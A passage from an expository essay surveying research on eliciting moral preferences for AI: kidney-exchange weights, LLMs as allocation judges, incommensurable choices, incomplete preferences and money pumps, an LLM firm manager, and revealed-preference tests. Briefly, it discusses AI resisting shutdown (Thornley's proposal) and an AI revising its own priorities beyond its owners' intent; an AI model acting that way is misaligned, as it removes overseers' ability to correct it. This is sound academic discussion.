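| Total score | | 2.0 | 1.9 |

These weights predict that people choose A with a probability of 1 / (1 + exp(−0.1)), or about 52%, but a program that ranks patients by their scores puts A ahead of B every time. If the weight on dependents were 0.5 instead of 0.7, A's score would drop to 1.8 and the program would always put B ahead.

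### Breaking ties in an exchange

Freedman and colleagues used their scores only to break ties. Suppose one patient has blood type A and a donor with type B, while two other patients have type B and donors with type A. The first pair can swap with either of the others, so two people get kidneys whichever swap the program picks, and one patient is left out. The adapted program decides in two steps:

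1. It finds the largest number of transplants possible, treating all patients alike.
2. Among the plans that achieve this number, it picks the one whose recipients have the highest total score.

No score can therefore justify saving one person instead of two. The researchers set this limit because their survey did not ask people to compare saving different numbers of patients.

Although the scores were used only to break ties, they strongly affected which patients got a kidney. In simulations of five years of daily matching, the original and adapted programs both found kidneys for about 62% of patients. The original program matched all eight types of patient at about the same rate, while the adapted one matched the top type nearly twice as often as the bottom type. Almost all of the difference was among pairs that are hard to match, such as those in which the patient has blood type O. When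 the researchers kept the ranking but shrank the gaps between scores to almost nothing, the matches barely changed. The results depended almost entirely on the ranking, so errors in the scores matter mainly when they change it.

Using a single ranking also overrules everyone who disagrees with it. Freedman (2020), in *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange*, used the same survey answers to estimate how weights vary across the population. When a new pair joins the exchange, the program scores the patients who could receive that pair's kidney using a set of weights drawn at random from that distribution. Unusual views therefore affect some of the scores, but less often than common ones.

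Freedman measured success by where each recipient stood in the ranking implied by the drawn weights, with 1 the best of eight places. The average was 3.24 for the new program, 3.66 for the one using a single set of scores, and 4.06 for the one that counted all patients equally. All three programs matched about 62% of patients. The result partly follows from the design, since only the new program was built to satisfy the rankings by which Freedman judged all three. More importantly, the new program gives patients with low scores a better chance. However, two identical patients may fare differently because the program drew different weights.

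### People change their answers

All of this assumes that people would give the same answers on another day. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, tested this by asking people to judge 60 pairs of patients in each of ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs appeared in every session, with the patients and features in a different order. The researchers analysed answers from 19 people in one study and 52 in another, after excluding those who answered fewer than half the questions.

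People departed from their usual answer about 10–18% of the time on controversial pairs and at most 1% of the time on uncontroversial ones. Only five of the 52 people in the larger study never changed their answer to a repeated pair. Someone who flipped a coin for all 20 showings of a pair would depart from their more common answer about 41% of the time, so people were far from random.

One controversial pair closely resembled the worked example, with two more features. Patient A would gain 10 years and had one dependent, while patient B would gain 20 and had none. Across all sessions, people chose A 53% of the time and departed from their usual answer about 14% of the time. A majority that small could easily disappear if the researchers ran the survey again.

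Haste doesn't seem to explain the inconsistent answers. On this pair, people spent an average of 13.7 seconds on answers that broke with their usual choice and 9.1 seconds on those that didn't. They were least consistent when their fitted weights gave the two patients similar scores. This is a problem for the method, because close calls provide the most information about how someone trades one feature against another.

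Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a model to each person's answers in each session. In the larger study, two models of the same person agreed on 80% of all possible pairs, while models of two different people agreed on 73%. The gap is small partly because 60 answers are too few to recover a person's rule exactly. Even simulated participants who followed a fixed rule perfectly reached only 89%. The models used to compare different people were also more precise, because they drew on all of each person's sessions, so the comparison probably understates how much people resemble themselves.

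### Moral change or noise

A person can give a different answer without having changed their mind. Someone whose weights put A and B almost level, as in the worked example, would choose A about 52% of the time and contradict themselves on about half of repeat showings. Someone else might answer differently because they have stopped caring about dependents. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) measured changes in answers separately from changes in the rule that best fits those answers, to distinguish these cases.

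Their study included 404 people who completed at least three sessions of 60 pairs, with six pairs repeated twice in every session. On average, people changed their answers to the repeated pairs 6–20% of the time, depending on the pair. The researchers also fitted a rule to each person's answers in each session and checked how often the rules from different sessions agreed on 10,000 random pairs, after allowing for agreement by chance. They then split people at the median on both measures:

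| | Fitted rules more alike | Fitted rules less alike |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Steadier answers | 147 people, who began with fairly simple rules and relied more and more on their top feature | 49 people, who began with more complex rules and also simplified them |
| Less steady answers | 55 people, who used many features throughout | 153 people, who also used many features but kept changing their importance |

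The last group was the hardest to predict. Neural networks trained on each person's own answers had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for this group than for the steadiest one. When GPT-2, a much older language model, was trained on everyone's answers together, the difference was five points. Predictions for the least steady people also tended to be worse when the training answers were older.

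Suppose a woman judges the same pair of patients in five sessions and chooses A, A, B, B, B. An AI can't tell from these choices alone whether she changed her mind or was just tired and wavering. If she has realised that obesity, which had counted against B, is often beyond a patient's control, the AI should follow her later answers, because averaging all five would keep some weight on a view she has rejected. But if she was just tired and wavering, her last answer deserves no more weight than her first, and the AI should average all five or ask again when she is rested.

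People who steadily used fewer features in later sessions may have worked out what matters to them, or they may have become bored and taken a shortcut. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone cannot show which happened and that researchers need to collect people's reasons too. Their study lasted two weeks at most, so it may have missed slower changes that come with illness, parenthood or age.

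### Reasons the weights leave out

In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) asked 20 members of the public to explain their judgements aloud. One interviewee first said that the hours a patient could work after a transplant shouldn't matter, but while comparing two patients began to treat those hours as a sign of quality of life. Without the explanation, the choice would have looked inconsistent. Four of the 20 changed an opinion during the interview, and six were unsure of their judgements.

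Many interviewees liked the idea of giving each feature a weight, but their reasoning often didn't fit it. Half of them used thresholds or other nonlinear rules. For example, one person thought that having children mattered, but that having two mattered no more than having one. If this person gives a patient 1 point for having any number of children, the best fixed weight is 0.5 points per child. That weight undervalues the first child by half and adds half a point for the second, which the person wouldn't do.

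Others thought dependents mattered only if they were young, so the weight on one feature depended on another. Some ignored small differences and then decided by whichever important feature remained. Several had moral reasons for leaving a feature out, such as not wanting to punish people for obesity caused by poverty or genes. A fitted weight near zero could reflect either this kind of objection or indifference to the feature.

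Simple models may still predict most choices well. In *Towards Stable Preferences for Stakeholder-aligned Machine Learning*, Sheraz, Skorburg and colleagues (2024) correctly predicted 86–92% of answers in Duke University's repeated kidney surveys. With their best method, one model for everybody did about as well as a separate model for each person, and adding a measure of each person's stability helped only sometimes. However, most of the pairs of patients in the surveys were generated at random, and many of those were probably easy to choose between. High overall accuracy is weak evidence that a model handles the hard pairs, or that it reaches its answers for reasons people would accept.

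### Declining to choose

Most of these surveys force people to pick a patient. In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) showed 62 people 15 pairs of patients and also let them choose to flip a coin. Participants chose the coin flip in 275 of their 930 answers. Another 60 people judged the same pairs without that option.

Many people who flipped a coin leaned towards one patient but preferred not to decide. If they had flipped only when they considered the two patients equal, splitting the flips evenly between the patients should have reproduced the results of the forced choice. Instead, the group that had to choose picked the more popular patient 83% of the time, while the figure for the group that could flip a coin was 77% with the flips split evenly and 89% with them left out. Assuming the two groups were alike, people who flipped a coin would have picked the more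 popular patient about 71% of the time if they had been forced to choose.

McElfresh and colleagues list several possible reasons why people choose to flip a coin between two patients. The patients may be too similar, both may seem to deserve the kidney, or each may be better in some respect. Some people don't want to "play god" and would rather someone else took responsibility. A lottery seems a good response if the patients really are equal, but if a person is torn, more information or discussion might help. An algorithm that records every coin flip as half a vote for each patient treats all these cases as ties.

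### Language models as judges

Language models will answer such questions without a special survey first. In *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2026, first released in 2025), Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues gave several models the same pairs that people had judged in earlier research. The models included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, three versions of Gemini (1.5 Pro to 2.5 Pro), DeepSeek-V3 and R1, and Llama 3.3 70B. They date from 2024 and early 2025, so current models may behave differently.

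When patients differed only in age or drinking, the models nearly always chose the younger patient or the lighter drinker, as most people did. They matched people's choices less consistently on dependents, and Claude 3.5 Haiku even preferred patients with fewer of them. The models also combined features differently from people. People usually put age before drinking, but they still tended to prefer a healthy 70-year-old who rarely drank to a 30-year-old heavy drinker with skin cancer in remission. Both DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, regardless of other features, while Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 always chose the lighter drinker.

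When people disagreed about which of two patients should get a kidney, the models often chose the patient that fewer people chose. They gave more weight than people did to years of life gained and hours of work after the transplant, and less to time on the waiting list. For many models, having dependents or drinking less also did not make up for a patient's serious crimes.

Across 14 comparisons, people chose the less popular patient 17% of the time. For the models, this figure ranged from 0.24% (Llama 3.3) to 6.19% (Claude 3.5 Haiku). The comparison isn't entirely fair, because each model answered the same questions 60 times, while the human figure comes from many people, who would disagree with each other even if each were very consistent. Dickerson and colleagues reply that a hospital using one model would apply that model's choices to every patient, so even a good model would replace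 a range of opinions with one.

The models also rarely chose to flip a coin when given the option, although Claude 3.5 Haiku did so more than the rest. Offering them answers such as "Both patients are too similar" or "I need more information" made little difference overall. A doctor who saw only the recommendation would have no sign that people find the case hard.

The researchers then trained four smaller open models on 30 decisions from each of 132 people and tested them on ten more from each. The best, Qwen-3-14B, improved from 58% to 77% correct when it had to choose a patient, and from 45% to 66% when it could also flip a coin. A simple decision tree trained on the same data did about as well (78% and 64%), so the language model's general knowledge added little.

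Training made the models' preferences about drinking and dependents more like people's. It also taught them to flip coins, but more than 60% of their flips came in cases where the person had made a choice, and they missed more than 75% of the cases where the person had flipped a coin. A developer who checked only how often the models expressed indecision would wrongly think that training had fixed the problem.

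### Is an imperfect rule still fairer?

People who favour these methods can reply that unaided human judgement has the same faults, where they are harder to see. If a judge departs from their own usual view in 14% of close cases, two identical patients may get different answers on different days. A written rule treats them alike, and patients can read it and object to it. Some of the interviewees wanted AI for this reason, including a few who worried about their own biases, such as favouring parents because they had children themselves. An exchange also needs a rule, because the best set of swaps is too complex to find by hand, and even breaking ties at random is a rule.

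This is a good reason to have an explicit rule, but not a reason to take the weights from a survey. A committee could also set explicit weights, and it could publish its reasons and consult patients and doctors. Freedman and colleagues surveyed online workers with no stake in the outcome, and they advise against using the resulting weights in a real exchange. Consistency also has a drawback when the rule is wrong, because a fixed ranking puts the same kinds of patients last every time, while the mistakes of erratic judges fall on different patients.

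How a rule handles close calls matters a lot. Dickerson and colleagues recommend that AI systems show several defensible answers with their frequencies, and let users defer a decision in a way that others can review. For the pair in the worked example, a system could report that people split about 52 to 48 and leave the choice to a lottery or a committee, instead of naming patient A. Most of the interviewees would probably want something similar. Thirteen of the 20 thought AI could be useful in allocating kidneys, but 17 wanted it used cautiously and with substantial human oversight.

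## Choices between values with no common scale

Someone who flips a coin to decide which of two patients gets a kidney may think their claims are equal. Or she may think that neither claim is stronger and that they aren't equal either, in which case philosophers call the options incommensurable. Her preferences then violate completeness, so no utility function can represent them.

The standard example comes from Jean-Paul Sartre. During the Second World War, one of his students had to choose between joining the Free French to fight the Nazis and staying at home with his elderly mother. He found neither option better. To find out whether he thought them equal, philosophers use the small-improvement test. Suppose he learns that he could do slightly more for the Free French than he had thought. If the two options had been equal, joining would now be better, by transitivity. If he is still as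 torn as before, they were not equal.

The test rules out equality, but a student who didn't know which option was better might also remain torn. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, separates the two cases by imagining that the student knows exactly how much he would contribute and how his mother would fare. The choice still seems hard, because these facts don't establish how much one is worth in terms of the other. A third possibility is vagueness. The philosopher John Broome has argued that "better than" has borderline cases, much as "bald" does. On that view it is indeterminate whether joining is better, whereas on the stricter view it is false that joining is better. Wang leaves open which view is right.

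Incommensurability holds between options rather than between kinds of value. In Wang's example, someone is choosing between a holiday in Lisbon, which is cheaper, and one in Barcelona, which has Gaudí's buildings. Money and architecture are different kinds of value, but if Lisbon were only one euro cheaper, an admirer of Gaudí would easily choose Barcelona. The example also shows that a hard choice can be unimportant, since flipping a coin seems a fine way to choose a holiday but not to make the choice Sartre's student faced.

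### Weights and frontiers

Engineers have two standard ways to make a machine pursue several objectives. Scalarisation combines the objectives into one score, usually a weighted sum, and picks the option with the highest score. Pareto optimisation removes every option that another option beats on one objective and at least matches on the rest. The remaining options form the Pareto frontier.

Suppose a foundation can fund one of four programmes. It counts how many people each would teach to read and how many more people would live to sixty. To scalarise these counts, or combine them into a single score, it also has to decide how many people learning to read would be worth as much as one more person living to sixty.

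| Programme | Learn to read | Reach sixty | Score at 9 readers per birthday | Score at 11 readers per birthday |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Evening classes | 120 | 2 | 138 | 142 |
| Clinic | 20 | 12 | 128 | 152 |
| Mixed programme | 65 | 6 | 119 | 131 |
| Mobile library | 60 | 1 | 69 | 71 |

The classes win by 10 points if a sixtieth birthday is worth 9 readers, and the clinic wins by 10 if it is worth 11. Probably none of the trustees could say whether it is worth 9 or 11, but the program outputs a winner either way.

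Pareto optimisation removes only the mobile library, which the mixed programme beats on both counts. It keeps the mixed programme, although a weighted sum would never rank that programme first, even for trustees who want some of both goods. The classes and the clinic average 70 readers and 7 birthdays, compared with the mixed programme's 65 and 6, so at any exchange rate at least one of them scores higher than the mixed programme.

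Self-driving cars use scalarisation many times a minute. As Wang describes it, the planning software adds up weighted penalty terms for safety, comfort, progress, lane position and energy use, and takes the path with the lowest total. Engineers adjust the weights until the car drives acceptably in test scenarios. Nobody claims that the weights express a defensible view of how to distribute risk between passengers and pedestrians.

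Liver allocation shows more clearly which choices engineering leaves to people. Sending donated livers further gives the sickest patients a better chance wherever they live, but longer journeys can damage the organ and cost more. Wang recounts that in 2020 Dimitris Bertsimas and colleagues used historical US data to simulate hundreds of allocation policies. One policy ranked patients across the country by medical urgency, minus a fixed penalty for distance from the donor hospital. Once someone has set the penalty, a program can rank the candidates for each liver.

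For every policy, the researchers recorded total deaths, differences in access between regions, transport distance and how sick the recipients were. They could then eliminate any policy that did worse than another on some measures and better on none. Among the remaining policies, improving one measure meant worsening another. A simulation cannot determine how many deaths a fairer spread between regions is worth, and the researchers left the choice among these policies to policymakers.

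### Can an optimiser recognise a hard choice?

Wang argues that current AI agents can't tell when a choice is hard in this sense. The argument runs as follows:

1. An AI agent designed as an optimiser chooses by finding the best option, given its objectives.
2. When it has several objectives, it uses scalarisation or Pareto optimisation.
3. Scalarisation gives every option a number. Of any two numbers, either one is larger or they are equal, so there is no room for incommensurable options.
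4. Pareto optimisation leaves some options unranked, but they need not be incommensurable. The frontier can also contain options that are equally good, and pairs in which one option is obviously better. If eating cake is one of the objectives, for example, a slice of cake and preventing the Holocaust can both be on the frontier.
5. No later step in the usual process separates these cases.
6. Therefore, such an agent can't identify hard choices.

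The third and fourth premises are hard to dispute. The fifth describes what engineers do now, and they could add a step, as Wang later suggests. The conclusion therefore holds for current designs but doesn't limit what anyone could build out of optimisers.

A second argument, from Wang, is that an AI agent that recognised a hard choice could pick an option but couldn't resolve the choice. Wang counts a choice as resolved only when someone who had no preference comes to have one by deliberating, without learning any new facts. If Sartre's student thought it over and decided to fight, he would have changed what mattered most to him. An AI agent would have to revise its own objectives in a similar way. Some systems do adjust their reward functions, but through procedures that people designed for people's purposes.

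Wang doesn't prove that machines can't revise their objectives, but relies on expert opinion that none yet do so the way people do. It is also unclear whether anyone should want them to. An AI that can reorder its own priorities may do so in ways its owners never intended, and its decisions would be harder to explain. One reason to want this ability is that an agent that can only pick at random can't be fully accountable for the result, because a random pick breaks the link between its reasons and its action. But that matters only if AI systems can be accountable at all, which most philosophers doubt.

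Language models complicate the first argument because they can discuss Sartre's student at length and call his choice hard. Wang replies that a model asked to choose between Lisbon and Barcelona isn't weighing objectives of its own. It won't eat the seafood or save the money, and it produces its verdict by predicting text. Developers do balance objectives such as accuracy and harmlessness when they train a model, but they use a reward function, which is again scalarisation. An even split between a model's answers doesn't necessarily mean the choice is hard, since the same split can occur when the options are equally good or the model is uncertain.

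This reply leaves the practical question open. A traveller whose AI agent books her flight ends up in Lisbon whether or not the agent weighed the options, and an agent that could predict which choices people find hard would be enough for her. Wang accepts that this is possible in principle but doubts that anyone could collect the training data, because few people distinguish "incommensurable" from "equal" or "I'm not sure". The kidney experiments somewhat support that doubt, since training taught small language models to flip coins, but they did so mostly in cases where the person had made a choice.

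### What goes wrong if it can't

Wang names three problems for AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems act on human intentions and values. One of them, the "blockage problem", is that developers can't align an optimiser with values that have no exact exchange rate. Even if every expert agreed that efficiency and fairness both matter and that no precise weighting of them is correct, an engineer would still have to enter a number that all the experts reject.

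The "untrustworthiness problem" is that people may hesitate to rely on an agent that never finds anything hard. If Sartre's student had chosen instantly and without difficulty, we would think there was something wrong with him. This problem is the weakest of the three, because it depends on how people feel about machines. Wang concedes that people have long let ordinary software make decisions without expecting it to find them hard, but thinks AI agents are different because they do more kinds of work with less supervision.

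The "unreliability problem" is that reward inference can find a preference where there is none. A traveller's choice of Lisbon looks the same whether they preferred it all along, picked it at random or formed a preference only by thinking it over.

Wang holds that behaviour alone can never clearly separate incommensurability from equality or uncertainty, but experimental work suggests that this is too strong. In *Difficult Decisions*, Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill (2025) designed choices in which some answers are inconsistent with several broad kinds of complete preferences. Participants often gave such answers, and the researchers take this as evidence that people couldn't rank the options. But the choices involved uncertainty, and a person may be unable to rank two gambles for reasons other than a conflict between values.

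### A jury of reward models

Wang suggests giving an AI agent several reward models with slightly different weights and requiring them all to agree, so that the agent can recognise hard choices. The idea comes from the philosophers Alan Hájek and Wlodek Rabinowicz, who hold that two options are incommensurable when it is permissible to prefer either one. They compare a person torn between two options to a jury whose members each hold one of the permissible rankings.

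For example, the foundation's trustees might accept any exchange rate between 5 and 20 readers per birthday. An agent could then score the programmes at both ends of that range:

| Programme | Score at 5 readers per birthday | Score at 20 readers per birthday |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Evening classes | 130 | 160 |
| Clinic | 80 | 260 |
| Mixed programme | 95 | 185 |
| Mobile library | 65 | 80 |

Both models rank the mobile library last, so the agent can reject it. They rank the classes and the clinic in opposite orders, so the agent reports a hard choice. This conflict would remain if the classes taught one more person to read, or even 50 more, so the result passes the small-improvement test. The classes would rank first in both models only if they taught more than 100 extra people.

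Wang offers this as a concept and hasn't tested it. One weakness is that somebody still has to set the range. If the trustees accepted only rates from 11 to 20, the clinic would win outright and the agent wouldn't report a hard choice. The agent also treats two programmes as equal only if they match on both counts, so it would report any genuine tie between different programmes as a hard choice.

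The philosopher Ruth Chang explains hard choices differently. According to Wang, she holds that the values behind the options can be roughly comparable with no precise exchange rate between them, and that our reasons for choosing then "run out". Chang calls this relation parity and thinks there is always some reason not to pick arbitrarily between options on a par, even between Lisbon and Barcelona. She recommends that a machine facing a hard choice stop and wait for a person.

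Wang seems right to object that a car that handed every hard choice to its driver would be useless and probably dangerous. A less convincing objection is that AI systems don't respond to reasons, so a definition based on reasons can't apply to them. Chang's recommendation requires a machine to detect choices that are hard for people, which it could do without having reasons of its own.

### Ignorance, gambles and the need to act

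A minority of philosophers hold that choices are hard only because we don't know enough. On this view, called epistemicism, there is a correct exchange rate between readers and birthdays, and the trustees just don't know it. An optimiser could then treat the exchange rate as uncertain, like tomorrow's weather, and average over its possible values. Wang disagrees with epistemicism but doesn't argue against it.

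Even if epistemicism is true, averaging can favour different options depending on the unit used, with no change in the trustees' beliefs. Suppose they think the correct rate is equally likely to be 5 or 20 readers per birthday. The average is 12.5, which gives the clinic 170 points and the classes 145. But they could equally well count in birthdays. A reader is then worth either a fifth or a twentieth of a birthday, which averages an eighth, and the classes win by 17 to 14.5.

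Wang's jury is a version of the dominant model of incomplete preferences, which represents a person by a set of utility functions and counts them as preferring one option to another only if every function ranks it higher. Another objection is that this model conflicts with a plausible principle about gambles, as the philosopher Harvey Lederman shows in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023). The principle, which he calls Negative Dominance, is that if you prefer one gamble to another, you must prefer some possible outcome of the first to some possible outcome of the second.

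The foundation's agent would violate it. Suppose the trustees could toss a coin to choose between the classes and the clinic. The toss scores 105 on average at the lower rate and 210 at the higher one, while the mixed programme scores 95 and 185. The toss therefore beats the mixed programme in both models, but neither the classes nor the clinic does so alone. The agent would recommend the toss, even though it wouldn't recommend either possible result over the mixed programme.

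A defender could reply that the toss offers more of both goods on average. Lederman instead takes the conflict as a reason to look for a theory that keeps incomplete preferences and gives up the independence axiom. An organisation that adopted Wang's proposal would have to decide whether to accept an agent that gambles in this way.

Revealed preference theory assumes that preferences are complete, because people always choose something in the end. *Constructive Decision Theory* (2009) replies that a theory of what people want should allow for the indecision we recognise in ourselves, even if a theory of consistent choice need not. But people who can't rank their options still have to act. Bales, Cohen and Handfield point out in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences* that orthodox decision theory gives these people no advice, even though they are very common. An AI agent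 in that position can hand the decision to a person, pick at random or, if Wang's second problem has a solution, deliberate.

### Can someone exploit an agent with gaps in its preferences?

Gustafsson argues that incomplete preferences are irrational because they expose people to a money pump, as cyclic preferences do. In the simplest version, which comes from Chang, you own a Fabergé egg and a dollar. You have no preference between the egg and your long-lost wedding album, and adding or removing a dollar doesn't change that. Someone offers you the album for the egg and the dollar. You don't prefer what you have, so you may accept. Then the same person offers you the egg alone for the album, and again you may accept, which leaves you with the egg but without the dollar.

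Unlike someone with cyclic preferences, you were never under pressure to make these swaps. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley proposes blocking the pump with a rule that you never choose anything you like less than an option you have already turned down. After giving up the egg and the dollar, you would refuse the egg alone and keep the album. Thornley shows that the rule never requires you to act against your preferences, as long as your strict preferences are transitive, you know which offers are coming and you can predict your own later choices.

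The rule conflicts with a principle Gustafsson relies on, that whether a choice is rational depends only on what you can still get. Someone who had owned the album all along could accept the egg, while you would have to refuse it because of a dollar you no longer have. The rule looks odd as a requirement of rationality, but an engineer could easily program it, provided the program kept a record of what it had turned down. An organisation would need such a record too, because it could lose money if one department gave up the egg and another accepted it back.

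John Wentworth and David Lorell argue in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023) that incomplete preferences lead to worse outcomes even if nobody tries to exploit them. They imagine sharing a pizza, where either of them can refuse a swap, like the committee whose directors each had a veto. John ranks pepperoni first, then mushroom, then anchovy. David ranks anchovy first, then pepperoni, then mushroom. John would therefore refuse to swap mushroom for anchovy, and David would refuse to swap anchovy for pepperoni.

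John and David could both do better by signing a contract. Under it, John gives up his veto on moving from mushroom to anchovy with some probability, and David gives up his on moving from anchovy to pepperoni with some other probability. They set the probabilities so that they end up with anchovy exactly as often as before, but with pepperoni more often and mushroom less often, which suits them both. If both give up their vetoes, the pair has a complete ranking and acts like a single agent with a utility function. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that systems with incomplete preferences will tend to complete them.

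They present this as a sketch, and it assumes that both people expect the same offers. The right probabilities also depend on how often each offer comes up. This hardly matters for pizza, but if a foundation's trustees completed their preferences this way, their ranking of readers and birthdays would depend partly on which grant applications they expected to receive.

Sami Petersen replied in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) that an agent can avoid such losses without completing its preferences. Under Petersen's rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, the agent compares whole plans rather than single swaps. It may follow any plan that is acceptable now, provided that no other such plan was strictly better at an earlier stage. Petersen proved that an agent planning ahead by this rule never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even under uncertainty. Kaivanto's *Ensemble Prospectism*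 (2016) had already used every coherent way of completing a person's preferences to build a rule that resists a weaker money pump.

In the comments on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Wentworth objected that once the agent has picked a plan, it behaves as if its preferences were complete. Petersen answered that the agent might pick differently if it faced the same options again, so its choice doesn't reveal a strict preference. Both points are correct, and which matters more depends on the purpose. Thornley hoped to use gaps in an AI's preferences to keep it from resisting shutdown, which requires the AI to stay neutral while it carries out its plan. Petersen agreed that the paper's choice rule alone can't guarantee this and said that Thornley's proposal adds further requirements. Petersen's proofs do show that an agent with incomplete preferences can avoid money pumps if it plans ahead.

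### An AI manager with four stakeholders

A firm can avoid all these difficulties by deciding on its trade-offs in advance and writing them into a formula. Foster and Rawski, in *Aligning AI Decision-Making with Organizational Values*, tried this with a simulated firm whose decisions affect shareholders (SH), employees (EM), consumers (CU) and society (SOC). Their utility function is

U = (θ_SH · W_SH^ρ + θ_EM · W_EM^ρ + θ_CU · W_CU^ρ + θ_SOC · W_SOC^ρ)^(1/ρ),

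where each W is a group's welfare in dollars and each θ is that group's weight. The weights add up to one. The parameter ρ determines how easily a gain for one group makes up for a loss to another. When ρ is 1, the formula is an ordinary weighted sum and a dollar counts the same however unequal the result. As ρ falls, large gains for one group count for less and low welfare for another counts for more. If ρ fell without limit, only the worst-off group would matter.

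For example, the firm might weight two groups equally and compare a plan that gives each group $100 with one that gives them $196 and $16. With ρ at 1, the unequal plan scores higher, by 106 to 100. With ρ at 0.5, the unequal plan scores (0.5 × 14 + 0.5 × 4)², or 81, and the equal plan still scores 100. The firm therefore has to choose ρ as well as the weights, and ρ is probably harder to explain to a board.

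The manager was Llama-3.1-8B, a small open language model from 2024. Each of 1,000 scenarios gave the model two to five options for the firm's wages, prices or spending on social benefits, and described how each would affect the four groups. In one scenario, a wage of $7.07 gave shareholders $2,029 and employees $446, while a wage of $11.32 cost shareholders $31 and gave employees $2,507. Foster and Rawski estimated the weights that best explained the model's choices, first with no information about the firm and then with a prompt describing one of three types of firm. Finally, they trained a separate copy of the model for each type on 10,000 decisions that maximised a chosen version of the formula.

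| Type of firm | Source of weights | Shareholders | Employees | Consumers | Society |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Not described | Model's choices | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| Profit-maximising | Training target | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | After prompt | 0.57 | 0.41 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| | After training | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Balanced | Training target | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| | After prompt | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
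| | After training | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Non-profit | Training target | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| | After prompt | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.16 | 0.19 |
| | After training | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.35 | 0.27 |

For the profit-maximising and balanced firms, training brought the weights closer to the targets than prompts did. For the non-profit, training came closer on shareholders and consumers, but the prompt came closer on employees and society. Foster and Rawski had predicted that the trained models' weights would be statistically indistinguishable from the targets, but most were not. The estimates of ρ were consistent with the targets, though with wide margins of error. They were 0.91 for the balanced firm, against a target of 0.75, and 0.33 for the non-profit, against a target of 0.25.

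The profit-maximising manager's concern for employees is the most striking result. According to Ivey Business School, where both researchers work, Foster said that models told to maximise profit would object that paying the lowest acceptable wage was unethical. That probably explains some of the 0.41 estimated after the prompt. But the estimates assume a fixed amount of randomness in the model's choices. In this simulated firm, a higher wage takes a dollar from shareholders for every dollar it gives employees, so if the model sometimes picked a higher wage by mistake, that would look like concern for employees.

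Training also changed behaviour outside the task. The researchers asked each model whether to sacrifice two poorly performing employees to save a box of $10,000 in shareholder profit from a runaway trolley. The model trained to maximise profit chose the money all 20 times, and the other models never did. It also scored higher than the untrained model on a psychopathy questionnaire. These tests were exploratory, and 20 nearly deterministic answers to one question are closer to a single observation than to 20. Still, the results give a company reason to check what else has changed after it trains a model on its priorities.

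An explicit formula has an advantage over hidden weights because, if employees object to a decision, managers can trace it to the parameters and renegotiate them. But Foster and Rawski acknowledge that their method requires leaders who can state coherent priorities in advance, and Foster says that most firms haven't worked out what their values are. Directors who could agree only on a range for ρ might do better to run the formula at both ends of it. If the range ran from 0.5 to 1, the ranking of the two plans in the example would reverse, which would show the directors that they still had to choose between them.

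## How consistent AI systems' own choices are

Foster and Rawski could estimate an AI manager's priorities only because its choices roughly fitted a formula. If a system's choices contradict one another, no utility function describes them, and people who delegate decisions to it can't predict its next choice from its past ones. Economists can test for such contradictions using only the choices and the prices the chooser faced.

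### The revealed-preference test

Suppose a food bank lets an AI agent spend $100 a week on rice and beans. In the first week, rice costs $1 a kilo and beans cost $2. In the second week, rice costs $2 a kilo and beans cost $1.

| Basket | Rice | Beans | Cost in week 1 | Cost in week 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bought in week 1 | 20 kg | 40 kg | $100 | $80 |
| Bought in week 2 | 35 kg | 30 kg | $95 | $100 |

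In week 1 the agent could have bought the second basket and had $5 left for more food, so it apparently prefers the first basket. In week 2 it could have bought the first basket and had $20 left, so it apparently prefers the second. If more food is better and the agent's preferences haven't changed, these two preferences contradict each other.

Economists call one basket revealed preferred to another if the buyer chose it when they could have afforded the other, or if a chain of such choices links the two. The food bank's agent violates the generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP), which requires that if basket A is revealed preferred to basket B, the buyer never chooses B when A costs less.

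The economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that a finite set of choices satisfies GARP if and only if some utility function makes every choice the best one affordable. If any function that always values having more will do, so will one that is continuous, increasing and concave, which means that a blend of two baskets is worth at least the average of the two. The theorem also provides a way to check. There must be a utility u for every basket and a positive number λ for every week such that, for any weeks s and t,

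u(s) − u(t) ≤ λ(t) · (cost of basket s in week t − amount spent in week t).

For the agent, this means u(2) − u(1) ≤ −5λ(1) and u(1) − u(2) ≤ −20λ(2). Adding the two gives 0 ≤ −5λ(1) − 20λ(2), which is impossible when both λs are positive.

GARP either holds or fails, so Afriat also devised the critical cost efficiency index to measure how badly it fails. Under this index, a basket counts as affordable only if it would have cost at most a fraction e of what the buyer spent. When e is 1, the agent's two comparisons conflict. If e falls below 0.95, the $95 basket no longer counts as affordable in week 1, which removes one of the comparisons and so the conflict. The agent's index is therefore 0.95. *Motives for Delegating Financial Decisions* (2023) explains that someone who scores 0.95 maximises her preferences as if her income were only 95% of her budget.

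Andrews points out that the index can equal 1 even when GARP fails. If the agent had bought 33⅓ kg of each food in week 2, that basket would have cost exactly $100 in week 1. The purchases would still conflict, but the slightest reduction in e would remove the conflict. Such ties are extremely unlikely when prices are drawn at random.

Two weeks of shopping are a weak test of consistency, because an agent that picked a random point on each week's budget would contradict itself only one time in nine. Experiments therefore use many more budgets.

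### GPT-3.5's near-perfect scores

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, had GPT-3.5 Turbo divide 100 points between two goods at 25 sets of prices. They repeated this 100 times for each of four pairs of goods, and gave people in the United States the same tasks. When simulated subjects chose at random across 25 budgets, 99.9% of them violated GARP. The table shows average efficiency indices.

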